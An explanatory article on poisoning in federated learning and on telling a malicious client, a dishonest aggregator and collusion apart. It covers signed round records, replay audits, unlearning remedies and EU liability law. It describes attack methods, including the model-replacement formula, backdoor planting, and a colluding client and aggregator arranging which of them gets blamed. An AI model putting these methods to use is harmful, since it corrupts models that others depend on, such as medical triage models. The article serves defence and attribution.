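# Who poisoned the model? Telling client misconduct, aggregator misconduct and collusion apart in federated learning

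## How a shared model is trained, and how it can be corrupted

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that hold them. Google researchers introduced the method in 2017. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) lists text prediction on phone keyboards, speech recognition in voice assistants and video recommendation among the method's uses, and healthcare among the industries that use it. Each participant, called a client, trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting change to the model. A central computer, the aggregator, combines these changes and sends the improved model back to the clients.

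The aggregator never sees the data behind a client's contribution, and the clients never see how the aggregator combines what they sent. A trust boundary separates the two sides, meaning that neither can see or vouch for what the other does. If the finished model turns out to be corrupt, the clients, the aggregator, or both together may have corrupted it, and the model can look the same in every case.

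### One training round

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round t the aggregator holds the current global model, w(t), which is a long list of numbers (the model's parameters). It sends a copy to all the clients or to a random selection of them. Each client trains its copy on its own data, and this shifts the parameters a little. The client then subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. The difference is its update, g, and the client sends it to the aggregator. The aggregator puts the updates of the round through an agreed formula, the aggregation rule, and adds the result to the model. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, write the step as

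w(t+1) = w(t) + α · Agg(g1, …, gn)

where n is the number of clients, Agg is the aggregation rule and α, the learning rate, sets how far the model moves in one round. The aggregator sends out w(t+1), and the next round begins.

The simplest rule is to average the updates. A common variant gives more weight to clients with more data. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tabulated 14 federated-learning platforms from industry and universities. All 14 offer averaging, and the table lists no security guarantee for 11 of them. The weakness of averaging is that every update affects the result, however odd it is. Taking the median instead ignores a single extreme value, even when it comes from an honest client.

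### Poisoning

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the global model during training. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), separates attacks that degrade a model on all inputs from attacks that change its answers only on a small set of inputs.

A client can poison the model through its data. In label flipping, for instance, it relabels its pictures of the digit 1 as 7 and then trains exactly as the protocol prescribes. The client computes its update correctly, but from false data, so checking its arithmetic won't reveal the fault.

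A client can also skip honest training and write the update itself. With a plain average of n updates, a single client can set the result to any value T by sending n·T minus the sum of the other updates. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues prove this for any weighted sum in which the client's weight is not zero. They also point out that, although the client needs to know the sum of the other updates, it can often guess it. When a model is close to finished, updates change little from one round to the next, so the client can subtract its own share from the last published result and estimate the rest fairly well.

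A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird but handles other pictures normally, so routine accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning training data or by manipulating updates. In the paper's word-prediction experiment with 80,000 participants, 8 clients that manipulated their updates were enough for the backdoor to work half the time, while poisoned data alone required 400 clients to achieve the same result.

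Those 8 clients could scale up their updates, but Chen and colleagues doubt that a careful attacker would, because scaling visibly damages the model's performance on its ordinary task. They reran six backdoor attacks without scaling. Only 1 to 10 per cent of the clients were malicious, the aggregator picked participants at random, and devices and connections were uneven. The attacks succeeded less consistently under these conditions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack stayed weak on both tabular datasets, while several attacks still worked well on images and text. Client poisoning is therefore a real threat, but a less reliable one than idealised tests suggest.

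A dishonest aggregator doesn't need such tricks, because it computes the next model and can publish a different one. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom, 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, notes that an aggregator can manipulate the combining step, change how much weight each client gets, or send different global models to different clients in the same round (a forked model).

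### The suspects, and the innocent explanations

A single client or several clients may have corrupted the model. Several clients can divide a harmful change among themselves so that each update looks ordinary. One party may also run several false clients, known as Sybils. The aggregator may have acted alone or worked with some of the clients, for example by showing them what the others sent or by giving their updates extra weight.

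The number of clients an attacker controls matters when the aggregator is not involved in the attack. Chen and colleagues consider a system with 100 clients, from which the aggregator selects 10 at random each round. To have a 99 per cent chance of controlling at least 4 of those 10, an attacker must control 71 of the 100. An aggregator that takes part in the attack could remove this obstacle, because it selects the clients.

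Many studies nevertheless rule out a dishonest aggregator from the start. Jia and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised it. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues make a similar assumption because a rational manager has no interest in damaging its own model. This reason is weak because it does not cover an aggregator that an intruder has taken over, or a manager who wants a model that works well and also carries a backdoor. Research on the privacy of updates makes weaker assumptions about the aggregator's honesty. *Flamingo* (2023), a protocol for adding up updates without revealing them, allows for one adversary that controls both the aggregator and a bounded share of the clients. It treats honest clients that lose their connection as a separate matter.

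A shared model may be corrupted without any misconduct. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a broad survey of the field, describes clients that fail to report, faults in the software that prepares a client's data, and noisy updates. Such failures usually do less harm than attacks but may well be more common, and a fault in data preparation is hard to find when nobody outside the client is allowed to look at the data.

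An unusual update can be correct. Patients with different diseases choose different hospitals, so an honest hospital with an unusual mix of patients will send an unusual update. Data whose distribution differs from client to client are called non-IID. The more the clients' data differ, the more the honest updates vary, and the harder it is to detect a malicious update among them.

### Signatures, commitments, proofs and hidden sums

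Methods for identifying who corrupted the model rely on a few cryptographic tools. One is the digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message and that anyone can check. If client 4 signs its update, the aggregator cannot alter the update unnoticed, and client 4 cannot credibly deny having sent it unless its key was stolen. The signature does not show how client 4 computed the update.

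A commitment fixes what a party sent before anyone reveals anything. To make one, a client publishes a short code that it computes from its update and a random number. Others cannot read the update from the code, and the client cannot later show a different update that matches it.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden values is true without revealing anything else about them. An aggregator could use one to prove that the model it published is the correct average of the updates in the envelopes. The proof would still be valid if half the updates were poisoned, because it only shows that the averaging was correct.

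Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the aggregator learn the sum of the clients' updates but no individual update. A common method uses masks. Clients 1 and 2 agree on a secret random number, say 37; client 1 sends its update plus 37, and client 2 sends its update minus 37. The masks cancel in the sum. Real protocols use far larger masks, so each message looks random on its own. Secure aggregation is meant to protect privacy, because an update can leak information about the data behind it. But it also makes it harder to identify the party responsible for an attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observe that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, because the aggregator can neither spot the abnormal update nor trace it to its sender.

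### Three histories with one result

A small example shows how similar client misconduct, aggregator misconduct and collusion can look. Four clients each send a single number as their update. The model starts at 0, α is 1, and the aggregation rule is the plain average. With honest training, every client would send 1 and the model should end the round at 1, but it ends at 2.

| History | Updates the clients signed | Their correct average | Published result | Who corrupted the model |
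|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2 | 2 | Client 4 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | The aggregator |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2 | 2 | Client 4 and the aggregator |

In history A, client 4 sends a 5 and the aggregator averages the four numbers correctly. In history B, all the clients are honest, but the aggregator publishes 2 when the average is 1. In history C, the aggregator first shows client 4 what the other three have sent. The two want a result of 2, so client 4 calculates 4 × 2 − 3 = 5 and signs a 5. The aggregator then averages the four numbers correctly.

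A client that sees only the published model sees a 2 in every case. Someone who holds the signed updates can tell B from the others, since four 1s do not average to 2, but A and C leave identical records. In C, the aggregator acted only by sending a private message before client 4 signed, and no later check of the signatures or the averaging can reveal that message.

The published change of exactly 2 does not reveal the leak, because client 4 could have produced it alone. Suppose every client sent 1 in the previous round and the published change was 1. Client 4 knows its own update and the number of clients, so it can work out that the others sent 3 in total. If it assumes they will send the same updates again, it can calculate that it must send 5 to make the published change 2.

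History C also breaks an assumption behind much of the research, that malicious clients may know one another's updates but never those of honest clients. *FLAegis* (2025), a defence that removes suspicious clients before aggregation, makes this assumption. Chen and colleagues regard access to honest updates as impractical, because an attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss the deadline for its own upload. That objection is reasonable for an attacker who controls only clients, but an aggregator that joins the attack sets the deadline and receives the honest updates anyway, unless secure aggregation hides them.

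The record 1, 1, 1, 5 does not even prove that anyone cheated. Client 4 may be the hospital with the unusual patients, or a software fault may have multiplied its update by five. If the 5 is honest, 2 is the correct result of the round and there is no misconduct to attribute.

### The problem as a design requirement

Mohammed and colleagues, whose survey appeared on Preprints.org in May 2026, make resolving this difficulty a requirement for future systems. They call it "attribution across trust boundaries" and say a design should distinguish misconduct by clients, misconduct by the aggregator and collusion, because each needs different evidence and a different response. For example, expelling client 4 would be pointless in history B, and in history C it would leave the colluding aggregator in charge.

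The survey also extends the usual way of classifying attacks, which goes by what the attacker knows, what the attacker manipulates and what the attacker wants. It adds four dimensions:

- **Observability** is how much of the relevant evidence anyone can see. In the example the clients see a 2, while the aggregator sees four updates, or only their sum under secure aggregation.
- **Attribution granularity** is how finely blame can fall: on a training example, a client, a round, the aggregator, or only the federation as a whole. The record in history C leads to client 4 and stops there, with one of the two culprits.
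- **Required audit evidence** covers the material that a finding would need, such as training logs, signatures, commitments or zero-knowledge proofs.
- **Trust assumption** is the question of where the main threat lies and who controls that point. A method that takes the aggregator's honesty for granted would search among the four clients of history B for a culprit who does not exist.

Mohammed and colleagues use these dimensions to compare methods by qualitative judgement. They acknowledge that the field has no generally accepted benchmarks for accountability, and they do not claim to offer a fully specified system that meets their own requirement.

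## Why the response depends on who was responsible

Suppose ten hospitals train a model that sorts chest X-rays into urgent and routine, and an outside company aggregates their updates. After 200 rounds, a radiologist notices that the model marks any scan with a small white square in one corner as routine, however ill the patient is. Someone has planted a backdoor, and suspicion falls on hospital 7 because its updates have looked unusual for weeks.

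The hospitals can stop using the model at once without knowing who poisoned it. Repairing it and protecting future training is harder, because the right response depends on who was responsible. They can exclude hospital 7, remove its past influence from the model, roll back to an earlier version, replace the aggregator, or discard the whole training history and start again.

### What each remedy needs

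Excluding hospital 7 stops it from sending more updates, but only if the aggregator enforces the ban and identities are checked, since the hospital could otherwise return under another name. The backdoor stays in the model because the harmful updates were already incorporated in earlier rounds.

A rollback restores a version of the model from before the attack and discards everything learned since, including from honest hospitals. The consortium must know when the attack began, and *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that the aggregator does not know this. An attacker can also spread a backdoor over many small changes, as *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* notes, so there may be no clear line between clean and corrupt rounds. The consortium also needs a copy of the old model that the culprit has not altered.

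To replace the aggregator, the hospitals need a contract that lets them leave and a successor that can take over the training code and the members' keys, though the successor also inherits the corrupt model.

The model can be retrained from scratch without determining what happened the first time. But this means repeating the full training, and an unidentified culprit will take part again.

### Removing a client's past influence

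The most thorough way to remove hospital 7's influence is to retrain from scratch with the other nine, but all nine must then repeat all their work. FedRecover reduces that work by having the aggregator store every global model and every client's update during ordinary training. Once the aggregator has a list of malicious clients, it drops them, starts a fresh model and goes through the rounds again. In most rounds, it uses the stored history to estimate the remaining clients' updates instead of asking for them.

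The old updates do not fit the new run, because the clients computed them from a poisoned model. The aggregator corrects each one:

estimated update = old update + H · (new model − old model)

H describes how a client's update changes as the model changes. For a large model, H is an enormous matrix, so the aggregator approximates its effect from recent rounds in which the client sent real updates. In a model with one parameter, suppose hospital 3 originally received the value 10 and sent an update of −4, and in the same round of the new run the value is 8. If hospital 3's update falls by 0.5 for each unit the parameter rises, H is −0.5 and the estimated update is −4 + (−0.5)(8 − 10) = −3.

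Errors in these estimates can build up, so the aggregator requests real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last 5 rounds. It also requests them whenever an estimate is abnormally large. Over 2,000 rounds, the fixed schedule alone requires about 220 real updates per client.

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on a model that recognises handwritten digits, with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. The backdoor worked every time before recovery and 1 per cent of the time afterwards. Full retraining did equally well, but FedRecover saved the clients 88 per cent of the work on average. When the researchers replayed the old updates without correcting them, the models did little better than guessing.

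FedRecover also tests its method with faulty lists of malicious clients, which missed up to half of the malicious clients or named up to half of the honest ones. The recovered model was still about as accurate as a model retrained with the same faulty list, so the method added little error of its own, except under plain averaging when the list missed 40 per cent or more of the malicious clients. A false accusation can still do harm, especially in a small federation. A federation of 100 clients can spare a few honest ones, but a group of ten hospitals may have only one that treats children, and removing it would leave the group without that hospital's data.

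Cao and colleagues assume that the culprits are already known and that nobody has compromised the aggregator. Their method also needs a record of each client's updates, which secure aggregation hides. More than half of the industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues examined do not use secure aggregation, so many systems could keep this record. But the record creates a privacy risk, because an intruder who broke in after training would find every client's updates in it.

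Later methods need less history. *FedUP* (2025) uses only the clients' weights from the last round and disables selected connections in the model. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a short window of the malicious clients' updates and uses a substitute dataset to compute changes that cancel them. In tests on three datasets, the attacks' success rate fell to nearly zero. Both methods still require a list of clients to remove.

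Neither method lets the hospitals check that a suspect aggregator has carried out the removal. Research on a client's right to withdraw its data has begun to address this problem, known there as verifiable unlearning. Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, argue that clients currently have no reliable way to confirm a removal. Goswami (2026), in *PrivEraserVerify*, adds fingerprints that participants can check, and reports removal two to three times faster than retraining. In *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), clients commit to hashes of their contributions. The hashes add up in the same way as the contributions, so a departing client can detect a forged result. *EFU* (2025) uses encryption to make the aggregator carry out the removal, but it builds on methods in which the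 departing client does part of the work, which a poisoner has no reason to do. A removal request can also be an attack, as *FedMUA* (2025) demonstrates, so the consortium should not grant one just because a member asks.

Further training on clean data can repair a model without identifying who poisoned it. Cao and colleagues needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover on the digit task, and the error was much larger when the clean examples had a different mix from the training data. Hospitals that joined a federation to avoid pooling their scans may find it hard to assemble such a set.

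### The same backdoor with three different culprits

The table shows what each remedy would achieve on its own, depending on who planted the backdoor.

| Remedy | Hospital 7 did it | The aggregator did it | They did it together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude hospital 7 | Stops the attack but leaves the backdoor | Loses honest data and leaves the culprit in charge | Removes one culprit; the other can continue |
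| Remove hospital 7's past influence | Can repair the model | Removes honest work, and the culprit runs the repair | Relies on a history that a culprit kept |
| Roll back | Repairs the model if the chosen version is clean; hospital 7 can attack again | Fails if the culprit supplies the old version | Fails for the same reason |
| Replace the aggregator | Leaves both the backdoor and the culprit | Stops the attack but leaves the backdoor | Leaves hospital 7 and the backdoor |
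| Discard everything and restart | Removes the backdoor, but hospital 7 takes part again | Achieves nothing lasting under the same aggregator | Achieves nothing lasting unless both leave |

If the aggregator is guilty, excluding hospital 7 makes matters worse. If each hospital holds the same amount of data, the consortium loses a tenth of its scans, perhaps including its only examples of a rare disease. The aggregator can still plant the backdoor again in the next round. Filtering out suspicious updates won't help, because the aggregator runs the filter.

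The aggregator can defeat a rollback by supplying a model that already contains the backdoor and labelling it "round 50". The hospitals can guard against this with little effort because they receive the global model every round. Each can keep a copy, or a short digital fingerprint of it, and check the version the aggregator supplies against that record. A match confirms that the hospital received the same model in round 50, but that model may already have been corrupt.

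Collusion makes the evidence unreliable. Suppose hospital 7 signs two updates for the same round, a harmful one that the aggregator uses and an ordinary one that it can file instead. If the aggregator files the ordinary update, an auditor who repeats the averaging will find that the published model doesn't match, and will blame the aggregator alone. If it files the harmful one, the model will match and the auditor will blame hospital 7 alone. The pair can therefore choose which of them is blamed, and the consortium will remove only one culprit.

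Hospitals that suspect an update was swapped can treat the old record as unreliable and start again under a new aggregator. They can also prevent future swaps by requiring every member to send the other hospitals a commitment to its update before the aggregator receives any updates.

### Blaming the wrong party and blaming nobody

The consortium can make two opposite mistakes. If it blames nobody, the culprit stays and may attack again, and honest hospitals may leave because they no longer trust the model. If it blames an honest hospital, it loses that hospital's data and damages the hospital's reputation. The real culprit, if there is one, also stays and may attack again, because the others think they have solved the case and stop looking. An attacker therefore has a reason to frame somebody.

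How much proof the consortium needs depends on what it plans to do. Let p be the probability that hospital 7 is guilty, F the cost of acting against it if it is innocent, and M the harm that acting would prevent if it is guilty. Acting is worthwhile on balance when p · M is greater than (1 − p) · F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

As a mild first step, the aggregator can quarantine hospital 7's signed update for a round, storing it but leaving it out of the model. If the hospital is innocent, the consortium goes one round without its contribution and can use the update later, slightly out of date. If that loss counts as 1 and the harm from another poisoned round as 9, quarantine makes sense once the probability of guilt exceeds 10 per cent.

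Expulsion harms an innocent hospital far more, say 90. It also prevents less additional harm, say 10, because quarantine has already stopped the harmful updates, so the threshold rises to 90 per cent. These figures are invented. Neither Cao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues provide real ones, since both measured attacks in experiments rather than in live systems. But expulsion should require more proof than quarantine under any plausible figures.

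A contract claim or a report to a regulator that names hospital 7 needs even stronger evidence, because it does little to protect the next training round and a false accusation would do the hospital damage that is hard to undo. A court or regulator will also apply its own standard of proof. The consortium can still report that its model was corrupted without saying who did it.

Quarantine needs limits, because a hospital that spends every round in quarantine has in effect been expelled. A dishonest aggregator could use quarantine to exclude an honest hospital, so the hospitals should decide together when to impose it. They also need a reversible step against the aggregator, such as refusing to install new models for a round while somebody else repeats its calculation. This causes a delay but doesn't require them to accuse anyone.

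### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places many of its duties on the provider of a high-risk AI system, roughly the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act requires such systems to log events, and its cybersecurity rules cover data poisoning. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the articles on logging and cybersecurity without changing them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The later date would normally apply to an X-ray model that counts as a medical device.

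These rules apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act also exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A purely academic consortium may therefore have none of these duties.

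The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply, and the 2026 amendments allow fines for a breach. An outside aggregator plainly supplies a service. It is less clear whether a hospital that sends updates supplies a component, or whether the logging duty extends to the updates of each training round. A consortium can avoid both doubts if its contracts require records of each round.

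The duty to report serious incidents will probably have little effect before December 2027. The duty itself was not postponed, and EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. But the duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that define those systems. When the European Commission proposed the amendments, it was still preparing guidance on reporting serious incidents.

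Compensation for an injured patient comes under a different law. The European Union's product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and covers products that enter the market or service after 8 December 2026. The original text said after 9 December, which would have left products from that day outside both directives, because the previous one covers only products from before 9 December. A correction in May 2026 changed the date, but the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* still gives 9 December.

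If a backdoor makes the model mark an urgent scan as routine and the patient is harmed, the patient can sue the company that sells the model without finding out who planted the backdoor. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose its relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. But showing that hospital 7 planted the backdoor would not reduce what the company owes the patient, because a third party's contribution to the damage does not lower the manufacturer's liability.

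Attribution matters once the company has paid and wants its money back. The directive lets it pursue other businesses that are liable under the same rules. Hospital 7 would be one of them only if its update counted as a defective component and the hospital as that component's manufacturer. This is arguable because the definition of a component includes intangible items, but the directive has no rule for a model that combines ten updates. If the hospital did not qualify, the company would have to rely on its contract or other national law. The hospitals cannot use the directive to recover the cost of retraining, because the directive compensates only natural persons.

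The directive also leaves open who manufactured a model that eleven organisations built together. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product. If a court decided that all eleven had developed this one, the patient could claim the full amount from any of them, including a hospital that had done nothing wrong. Patients generally have up to ten years from the product's launch to bring a claim, and up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear. A consortium that deletes its training record to make a clean start may lose the evidence it would need to recover the money from the culprit.

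## What counts as evidence against each party

A training record helps a consortium recover its losses only if outsiders can rely on it. If the aggregator alone keeps the log, a court has to take the aggregator's word that nobody edited it. Organisations in a dispute need transferable evidence, which a third party can check without trusting whoever presents it.

A log of an encrypted connection does not prove who sent a message, because both ends typically protect their messages with a shared key and either could have written any entry afterwards. A digital signature is better evidence because only one party holds the signing key.

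### Blaming one party, a group or nobody

*Accountability* (Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) gives a general definition of accountability for protocols that rely on partly trusted parties, such as notaries. It assumes that the protocol has a goal, such as a correct count of votes, and a judge, which is a procedure that decides from the evidence whom to blame. A protocol is accountable if the judge never blames an honest party and always blames somebody when the goal fails. The definition needs both conditions because a judge could meet the first by blaming nobody and the second by blaming everybody.

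*Automated Analysis of Accountability* explains that verifiability only lets people discover that the goal has failed, while accountability also identifies who caused the failure. Kuesters and colleagues proved that verifiability is a restricted form of accountability.

Accusations can also be more or less specific. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, write them as formulas in which dis(X) means that X misbehaved:

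- dis(client 4) blames one party.
- dis(client 4) ∧ dis(aggregator) blames both.
- dis(client 4) ∨ dis(aggregator) says that at least one of the two misbehaved, without saying which.

They call a verdict fair if it is true, so that it blames no honest party. A verdict against a broad enough group is fair whenever anyone has cheated, but it may be of little use. According to *IA-CCF* (2021), which describes a ledger that several organisations run together, earlier ledgers of this kind cannot identify the culprits once too many computers misbehave, so all the members share the blame.

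A verdict that only narrows the suspects to a small group can still justify a mild response. Suppose the ten hospitals know that hospital 7 or the aggregator cheated and have no reason to suspect one more than the other. Each then has at least a 50 per cent chance of being guilty. With the invented thresholds of 10 per cent for quarantine and 90 per cent for expulsion, the hospitals should quarantine hospital 7's updates but not expel it.

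The verdict also depends on what the judge can see. Graf and colleagues distinguish a public judge, who uses only published information, from a local judge, who acts for one participant and also knows that participant's secrets. They also allow for an outside auditor who receives evidence that the parties cannot publish. This would suit hospitals that want to keep their updates private.

A cheater may also make a protocol stop instead of corrupting its result. Secure aggregation is a form of secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result from private inputs. *Efficient Constant-Round MPC with Identifiable Abort and Public Verifiability* (Baum, Orsini and colleagues) describes a known weakness of such computation: a cheater can block the result and remain anonymous. *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, 2015)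 studies protocols that identify at least one malicious party whenever the run stops. The others can then exclude that party and start again.

Identifiable abort does not usually help against poisoning, because a poisoned round finishes normally. In all three histories of the four-client example, the aggregator publishes a 2, so the protocol does not abort and identifies no one.

### Logs that others can replay

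*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) shows how to obtain transferable evidence from ordinary distributed software. Every computer signs its messages and keeps a tamper-evident log of what it sends and receives. Any other computer can ask for the log and replay it through a reference copy of the program. If the replay produces a different message from the one the computer signed, the log proves that the computer broke the protocol, and anyone can repeat the check.

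Their example is a computer that has 10 units of storage to lend. If it grants 8 units to one customer and 5 to another before either returns any, each customer receives a reply that looks valid on its own. By comparing their signed replies, the two customers can prove that the computer promised 13 units. An aggregator that sends different models to different clients would leave similar evidence.

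Replay suits the aggregator because the aggregator mainly applies a fixed formula to messages from others. A client's update also depends on private data, which auditors cannot see. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Replaying its log does not reveal the false measurement. Similarly, a hospital could relabel urgent scans as routine before training and still pass a replay of that training.

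The method also requires programs that always give the same output for the same input. Local training usually shuffles the examples at random, so a hospital would have to log its random choices too. Every computer also needs an identity that it cannot replace after its misconduct is detected.

If the members want to catch every observable fault, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of computers, which limits PeerReview to systems of a few hundred. Ten hospitals are well within that limit. A network of phones would need random checks, which work in much larger systems but may miss some faults.

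### The record of one training round

The hospitals can apply these ideas by keeping a round record of the signed messages, commitments and outputs from each training round. They first need to agree on a list of public keys, which anyone can use to check the members' signatures. If the aggregator draws up this list alone, it can enter its own key under hospital 3's name and sign any message as hospital 3, so the hospitals should check the list with one another.

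The aggregator starts round 12 by sending out the model with a signed message that contains the name of the training run, the round number, the deadline and a hash of the model (a short digital fingerprint). Because the message is signed, the aggregator cannot later deny having sent hospital 3 that model. If hospital 5 holds a signed message for the same round with a different hash, the two messages prove that the aggregator forked the model, sending different versions to different hospitals.

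Hospital 3 trains the model and signs a reply that contains its update, the name of the run, the round number and the hash of the model it received. It can no longer deny having sent the update or claim that it started from another model. The hash also protects the hospital from being framed by a dishonest aggregator, which could send it a distorted model so that honest training produces a strange update. The signed messages would link that update to the distorted model.

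Including the round number in what hospital 3 signs prevents the aggregator from presenting the hospital's round 5 update as its round 12 update. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) requires signatures to cover the round number and other context for this reason. If the rules allow one update per round and hospital 3 signs two for the same round, anyone who obtains both can prove that the hospital broke the rules.

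Hospital 3 may prefer to publish only a commitment and send the aggregator the update privately, together with the random number that opens the commitment. It should sign this private message too. Otherwise, if the update doesn't match the commitment, the aggregator cannot prove that hospital 3 sent it. The aggregator must check that they match before it uses the update. If it doesn't, a hospital could commit to one update and deliver another, and the honest aggregator would appear to have falsified the result.

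Lesaignoux and colleagues use commitments in this way. Their clients scale each update to a fixed length, and the aggregator checks the length. If it is wrong, the aggregator stops and opens the commitment so that others can see the fault. The basic version assumes that clients and the aggregator do not collude, because a colluding aggregator could let a malformed update through. An extension removes this assumption by making each client prove that its update is well formed.

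When hospital 3's message arrives, the aggregator signs a receipt containing the message's hash and the round number. After that, the aggregator can no longer claim that the message never arrived or came too late.

The set of inputs closes at the deadline. The consortium publishes the list on an append-only board, a public record that people can add to but not delete from. In the protocol by Lesaignoux and colleagues, every validly signed submission that appears on the board before the deadline counts as an input. If the aggregator omits, replaces or adds one, its proof of correct aggregation fails. Publishing the list prevents the aggregator from quietly changing the inputs after seeing the resulting model, and prevents a hospital from later claiming that it submitted something else.

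The board's operators may also cheat. In *IA-CCF*, the computers that maintain the ledger sign their protocol messages, and users get receipts that anyone can check. If the ledger contradicts a receipt, an auditor can identify the computers that signed contradictory statements, however many of them misbehaved.

Requiring every client to post a commitment before any client delivers an update would prevent one form of collusion. Without this requirement, the aggregator in history C could leak the other clients' updates to client 4 in time for it to use them in choosing its own. Client 4 could still guess the other updates from the previous round's result. A client could also post a commitment and then fail to deliver its update, so the rules must cover that case.

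A public board also reveals which hospitals take part in each round. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest group signatures, which show that some member signed a message without showing which one. These signatures can still expose a member that submits twice in a round. But in the version they suggest, nobody can find out afterwards who signed, so the signature on a poisoned update would not identify the hospital that sent it. A consortium that wants to name individual poisoners would do better with ordinary signatures.

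### Recomputing the result

With the record complete, an auditor can take the two models that the aggregator signed, at the start of round t and at the start of the next round, and compare them with the listed inputs:

r = w(t+1) − w(t) − α · Agg(inputs)

The residual, r, is the part of the model's change that the inputs do not explain. The formula is an illustration and does not come from a published protocol, but auditing by recomputation is established. *Privacy-Preserving Accountable Computation* (Backes, Fiore and Mohammadi) describes it as the basic idea behind PeerReview and its extensions.

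In the four-client example, the model starts at 0, α is 1 and the aggregator publishes 2.

| History | Signed inputs | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| A: client 4 acts alone | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2 − 0 − 2 = 0 |
| B: the aggregator acts alone | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 |
| C: client 4 and the aggregator collude | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2 − 0 − 2 = 0 |

A non-zero residual is evidence against the aggregator, because the aggregator signed both models and no agreed calculation produces one from the other. A software fault could have the same effect, so the residual does not prove intent. Clients may also be at fault, because one of them may have signed a second, harmful update that the aggregator used but did not file.

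Rounding can also produce a small residual, because adding the same decimal updates in a different order may give a slightly different sum. The auditor could tolerate small differences, but if the tolerance is 0.001 per round, a dishonest aggregator can shift a parameter by 0.2 over 200 rounds without failing the test. Whole numbers avoid the problem because their sum does not depend on the order. Lesaignoux and colleagues convert updates to whole numbers because proofs about ordinary decimal arithmetic require too much computation, but the conversion would also make an exact recomputation possible. If the aggregation rule involves random choices, the record must include those too.

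A zero residual shows that the aggregator correctly combined the listed inputs, so suspicion moves to the inputs. It does not show that the aggregator is innocent. Histories A and C leave the same record, so any judge or formula that relies only on that record must reach the same verdict in both. Blaming the aggregator is unfair in history A, where it is honest, and not blaming it lets a culprit escape in history C.

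PeerReview has the same limit. In one of its examples, a customer breaks the rules by requesting storage before returning what it has borrowed. The lender notices but grants the request and keeps quiet. Others see only a proper reply, so they cannot expose the customer unless the lender shares what it knows.

Even a verdict against client 4 alone needs more than the record, because its 5 could come from honest but unusual data. The consortium can make some cases easier by writing stricter rules. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a shared storage system in which users choose how much space to contribute. Nobody can prove that a user who contributes nothing has done anything wrong unless the rules set a minimum, in which case anyone who refuses to store that much has broken the rules.

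The clients could similarly agree that no update may exceed 3. Client 4's signed update of 5 would then prove that it broke the rule, whatever its motive. But client 4 could send 3 and still move the average from 1 to 1.5. The limit would also exclude an honest hospital whose correct update is 5, so the consortium would have to consider natural differences between hospitals when setting the limit.

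The test in this form requires the auditor to see the updates. When secure aggregation hides them, a cryptographic proof can replace the recomputation.

### When one side says a message never arrived

Suppose hospital 3 is missing from the list for round 12. The hospital says it sent its update an hour before the deadline, while the aggregator says nothing arrived. Either may be lying, or the network may have lost the message.

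Hospital 3 can produce its signed update, but the signature shows only that the hospital wrote it. The hospital could have written it after the deadline and backdated it. The aggregator cannot prove that it received nothing. A receipt would settle the dispute, but a dishonest aggregator can refuse to send one, so the lack of a receipt is consistent with both accounts.

Graf and colleagues describe a similar problem in electronic voting. A voter knows she submitted a ballot and can see that it is missing from the public board. This is enough for her own local judge, but others must consider that she may be lying. In the hospitals' case, outsiders cannot even safely conclude that either hospital 3 or the aggregator misbehaved, because the network may be at fault.

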